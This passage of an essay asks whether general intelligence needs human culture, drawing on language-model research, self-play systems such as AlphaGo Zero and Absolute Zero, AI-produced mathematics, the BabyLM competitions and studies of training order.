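In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on other "structured problems", and named protein folding first. DeepMind made a breakthrough there with AlphaFold, but AlphaFold had no quick and accurate simulation of a protein to practise on, so it had to learn from protein structures that researchers had already determined by experiment.

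### The view that language models are a cultural technology

Language models have the breadth that AlphaGo Zero lacked, and they get most of it from human writing. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it is therefore a mistake to think of them as independent minds. They compare the models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned, and to markets, which condense a lot of information into a usable form. For example, a buyer who knows the price of tin does not need to know what happened at the mine. Similarly, someone who asks a model for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the people whom companies pay to rate the model's answers.

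Farrell and colleagues think that people and other animals also act on a changing world, form new ideas about it, and revise those ideas when the evidence goes against them. If no one made discoveries, there would be nothing worth passing on. They accept that an artificial system might do these things one day, but deny that making the present kind of model larger would be enough. A later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

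Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, tested part of this view. They asked 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several language models how to solve everyday problems without the usual tool. In one problem, they had to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, using a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The pot would work, while the lid goes with coffee but would not help. Children chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. The models did much worse, often choosing objects like the lid, although they were almost as good as people at identifying which objects go together.

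Another experiment used a machine that lit up when certain blocks were placed on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks lit it up by trying them. When researchers described the children's trials to language models, the models had trouble drawing the right conclusions. The comparison was not quite fair, because the models were only given descriptions of experiments that the children had chosen themselves.

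The models in both studies are also several generations old. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems can only pass on what people know. But the distinction that Yiu and colleagues draw may explain the improvement, because newer models have also learned by trial and error, which is not imitation. Farrell and colleagues may have been right about what a model gets from predicting text, but too quick to assume that developers would train models only that way.

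### Why a language model is not a second case

Even a language model that everyone agreed was generally intelligent would not be an independent second case for testing whether intelligence needs culture. It would have human culture in its history because its developers trained it on human writing. In the earlier calculation, q was the probability that an intelligence would have culture even if it didn't need it. For a system trained on the internet, q is 100%, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that all intelligence needs culture should still think so after seeing such a system.

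Different companies' models can't be counted as independent cases either, because they learned from much the same books and websites. If they all reason in a humanlike way, this may only reflect the text they share.

Language models provide some evidence about which parts of culture a learner can do without. A child gets the products of culture, such as words and techniques, while also taking part in it, with adults who respond to her, follow her gaze and correct her. A language model gets an enormous quantity of these products but very little of this interaction, at least until people begin rating its answers. It can still write competently about almost anything, which means that much of what humans usually learn with other people can be learned from culture's products alone, at least by a learner that can read more than any person could in thousands of years.

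Hassabis has suggested training a model only on text written up to about 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence that a model can go beyond what it learned from people. But the training text would include the work of Newton and Maxwell and Einstein's earlier papers, so the result would be little evidence about what a mind could do without learning from others.

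### Attempts to use less human material

Several groups have tried to reduce how much a system learns from people. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason without human examples of reasoning. After the usual training on text, it attempted problems in mathematics and programming, and a program rewarded it when its final answer was correct. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. It learned to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, though it sometimes mixed languages in its solutions, which made them hard to read.

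A language model that learns only from whether its final answer was right gets much less information from each attempt than AlphaGo Zero did. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* explains that the model may write more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before it gets that one result, which doesn't show which tokens helped. AlphaGo's search, by contrast, suggested a better choice at every move.

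It is also unclear how many new abilities such a model gains from its extra training. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that, given hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the ones with the extra training. This suggests that the training had mostly made occasional successes more reliable. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a model for longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some that the original had failed on every attempt. Whether a model gains new abilities probably depends on the amount and variety of its training.

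R1-Zero's problems still came from people. *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, describes a model that sets its own problems. It writes a short program and chooses an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or reconstruct the program from examples. The model is rewarded for setting tasks that it solves only some of the time, with larger rewards for harder ones. The only starting example was a program that returns its input unchanged. After this training, a fairly small model scored about 15 points higher on mathematics tests, although the training used only code. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned more from human text beforehand.

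DeepMind's AlphaProof used a similar cycle for mathematical proofs. It wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and learned from the ones that passed. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a companion program solved a fourth.

The broadest attempt to do without human examples was AdA, an agent DeepMind described in 2023. It practised on an enormous number of small tasks in simulated three-dimensional landscapes with movable objects and varying rules. It adapted to new tasks of this kind within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. This range of tasks is much wider than Go, but AdA could not read, count or plan a meal.

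| System | What it learned from | Human material that remained |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Games against itself | The rules, the scoring, the shape of the board and the search method |
| R1-Zero | Whether its answers were correct | Trillions of words of text, and the problems with their answers |
| Absolute Zero | Tasks it set itself | Text and code from earlier training, the programming language and the three kinds of task |
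| AlphaProof | Whether its proofs passed the check | Text and code, human proofs, about a million human problems, and the definitions and axioms |
| AdA | Success in simulated tasks | The simulated physics and the designers' idea of what counts as a task |

Every known system that learned without human text, including AlphaGo Zero, is fairly narrow, and none has the breadth of a language model. This may be because general intelligence needs something like a culture, or because human text is so easy to obtain and so useful that developers have had little reason to do without it. Yudkowsky's AGI Zero remains a conjecture, and no one has made a serious attempt at it on a large enough scale for a failure to count against it.

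David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think developers will soon have a reason to look beyond human examples. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has nearly used up the best human data, and that a system trained to imitate people will inherit their mistakes. A machine that had learned to reason from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. To correct that mistake, it would have to make predictions, act and observe the results. They propose agents that learn over months or years from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks. Their main example of success is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more.

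Silver and Sutton's argument about imitation is good, but their plan loses some of what made AlphaGo Zero work. A fitness programme might take a month to show results, so 4.9 million such trials, one after another, would take about 400,000 years. An agent could learn from many users at once, or practise in a simulation, but somebody would have to build it. Measurements can also mislead, since a low resting heart rate may be a sign of fitness or of illness. Silver and Sutton would let users guide the choice of what to measure, so people would still supply the goals.

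### Results that were not in the record

Mathematics is a good place to look for discoveries that a model could not have copied, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. It is harder to be sure that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, objected that GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature. He had listed the problems as open because he did not know of those solutions.

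A better case came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing program called Aristotle solved problem 728 on Bloom's list, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. A Lean version confirmed the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. He knew of no earlier solution, but said that people had proved similar results by similar methods.

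OpenAI made a much larger claim in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to TNW, they include a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, so the collection as a whole should not yet be treated as established. Even a Lean proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the definitions as someone wrote them down. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, and whether the result is new or interesting.

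If even a modest share of these results holds up, it will be very hard to argue that language models only rearrange what people have written. But the model started with centuries of mathematics, as a human mathematician does. Its results would show that it can add to a culture, but they would not be evidence that it could have produced them without one.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that adding to a culture requires finding new solutions, understanding why they work and explaining this to others. With Go, people did most of the understanding and explaining themselves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed millions of moves by professionals and found that their decisions became better and more original after AlphaGo appeared. A model that writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose could do more of the explaining, if its readers can follow it.

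### Learning from as little as a child

Language models also learn from many more words than children do. To see what a model can learn from a more childlike amount, the BabyLM competitions have since 2023 invited researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. The organisers' text included children's books, subtitles and transcribed conversations. Many of the tests measured whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair, such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks".

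The best entries in the 2023 competition did better than some models trained on trillions of words. Evidently a system can learn a great deal of English grammar without that much text, a body or parents. But the winning models went through the same text hundreds of times, which no child does, so the 2025 competition set a limit of ten. They were also far from generally intelligent, since they could judge the grammar of sentences well but could not draft a contract or find an error in a proof. Large models may need trillions of words more for everything else they know than for grammar.

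In 2024 the organisers also let entrants use pictures with the text, but none of the entries that used pictures beat the models the organisers provided for comparison. This doesn't show that seeing is useless to a child, because the pictures were not what a child would see while hearing those words, and the methods may have been poor.

Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues at New York University (2024) trained a network on something closer to a child's experience. An Australian boy had worn a head-mounted camera for a few hours a week between the ages of six months and about two years. The researchers took 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of the video, and trained the network to tell which frames and utterances had occurred together. When tested on which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball", it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.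 It also recognised some examples that looked quite different from anything in the video.

The network learned this from roughly 1% of the child's waking hours, with no inborn knowledge of objects or of other people's intentions. However, matching words with pictures is only a small part of learning a language, and the boy had helped shape the recording the network learned from. He had turned his head towards whatever interested him, and adults had talked about what he was looking at. The network therefore depended on the boy's body and childhood, even though it had none of its own.

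### Whether the order of training matters

Parents start with simple sentences, and schools teach addition before algebra. If a gradual start is essential to learning, artificial systems should need one too. In 1993 the psychologist Jeffrey Elman reported that a small neural network could not learn an artificial grammar with complex sentences unless it began with simple ones, or with a short memory that gradually lengthened. He suggested that a child's limited memory might be an advantage. Six years later Douglas Rohde and David Plaut repeated the work and found that their networks learned at least as well when given the full language from the start.

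Later studies have mostly supported Rohde and Plaut. Xiaoxia Wu and two colleagues (2021) trained image-recognition networks on pictures ordered from easy to hard, from hard to easy and at random. The order made little difference in standard conditions, though starting with easy pictures helped when training time was short or many labels were wrong. In the first BabyLM competition, ordering the text by difficulty was one of the most popular approaches, but it brought small gains at best.

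The order of training tasks matters more when a system learns from success and failure than when it learns by prediction. A model predicting text gets some feedback on every word, even in a difficult sentence. But suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and learns by comparing the successes with the failures. If its chance of success is 30%, it will have at least one of each about 94% of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, this happens less than 1% of the time, and the model usually learns nothing. A system that learns this way therefore needs tasks near the edge of its ability. Self-play provides them automatically, because the opponent is always about as good as the system itself.

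The learner can also work out for itself what order to learn things in. In Eppe and Oudeyer's interview, Oudeyer describes machines that focus on whatever they are currently getting better at predicting or controlling. They stop working on what they have mastered and what they can't yet learn. When his group gave such a system a simulated vocal tract, it went through stages much like those of a babbling infant, although nobody had programmed the stages.

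Poor input early in training can do lasting harm to a neural network, as early visual deprivation can to a kitten. Alessandro Achille and two colleagues first trained image-recognition networks on blurred pictures. If the blurring went on too long, the networks never fully recovered, however many sharp pictures followed. But when Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a second language late, the models did not have the difficulty that human adults have. The difficulty appeared only when the researchers deliberately made the networks harder to change partway through training. Artificial networks can therefore have sensitive periods too, but at least the one for second languages seems to depend on how the learner works rather than on what it has to learn.

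### Whether training is a childhood

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and, like a child, improved gradually. It needed no protector, because losing did it no harm, and its opponent took the place of a teacher. A language model also begins with random connections, practises where its mistakes usually do little harm, and later gets something like lessons from people who rate its answers. Training therefore provides much of what childhood does, and can reasonably be called a functional substitute for it.

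Calling training a childhood would stretch the word. No parent looks after the system, and it doesn't grow, since the network usually starts at full size. A trained network is also a file that its developers can copy a million times, and every copy can work immediately. If each copy counts as an individual, none of them had a childhood, though all depend on the training of the original.

Counting the original's training as the copy's childhood, much as people count bodies somewhere in a model's history, reduces the claim to saying that ability has to come from somewhere, which hardly anyone denies. Turing's sixty programmers would have written it in by hand. All the capable systems described here learned gradually, and nobody knows how to write an equally capable one directly. But protection, a teacher and a fixed order of lessons look much less essential. Whether a learner needs them depends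 on how much harm its mistakes do, how it gets feedback and how easily it can still change later.
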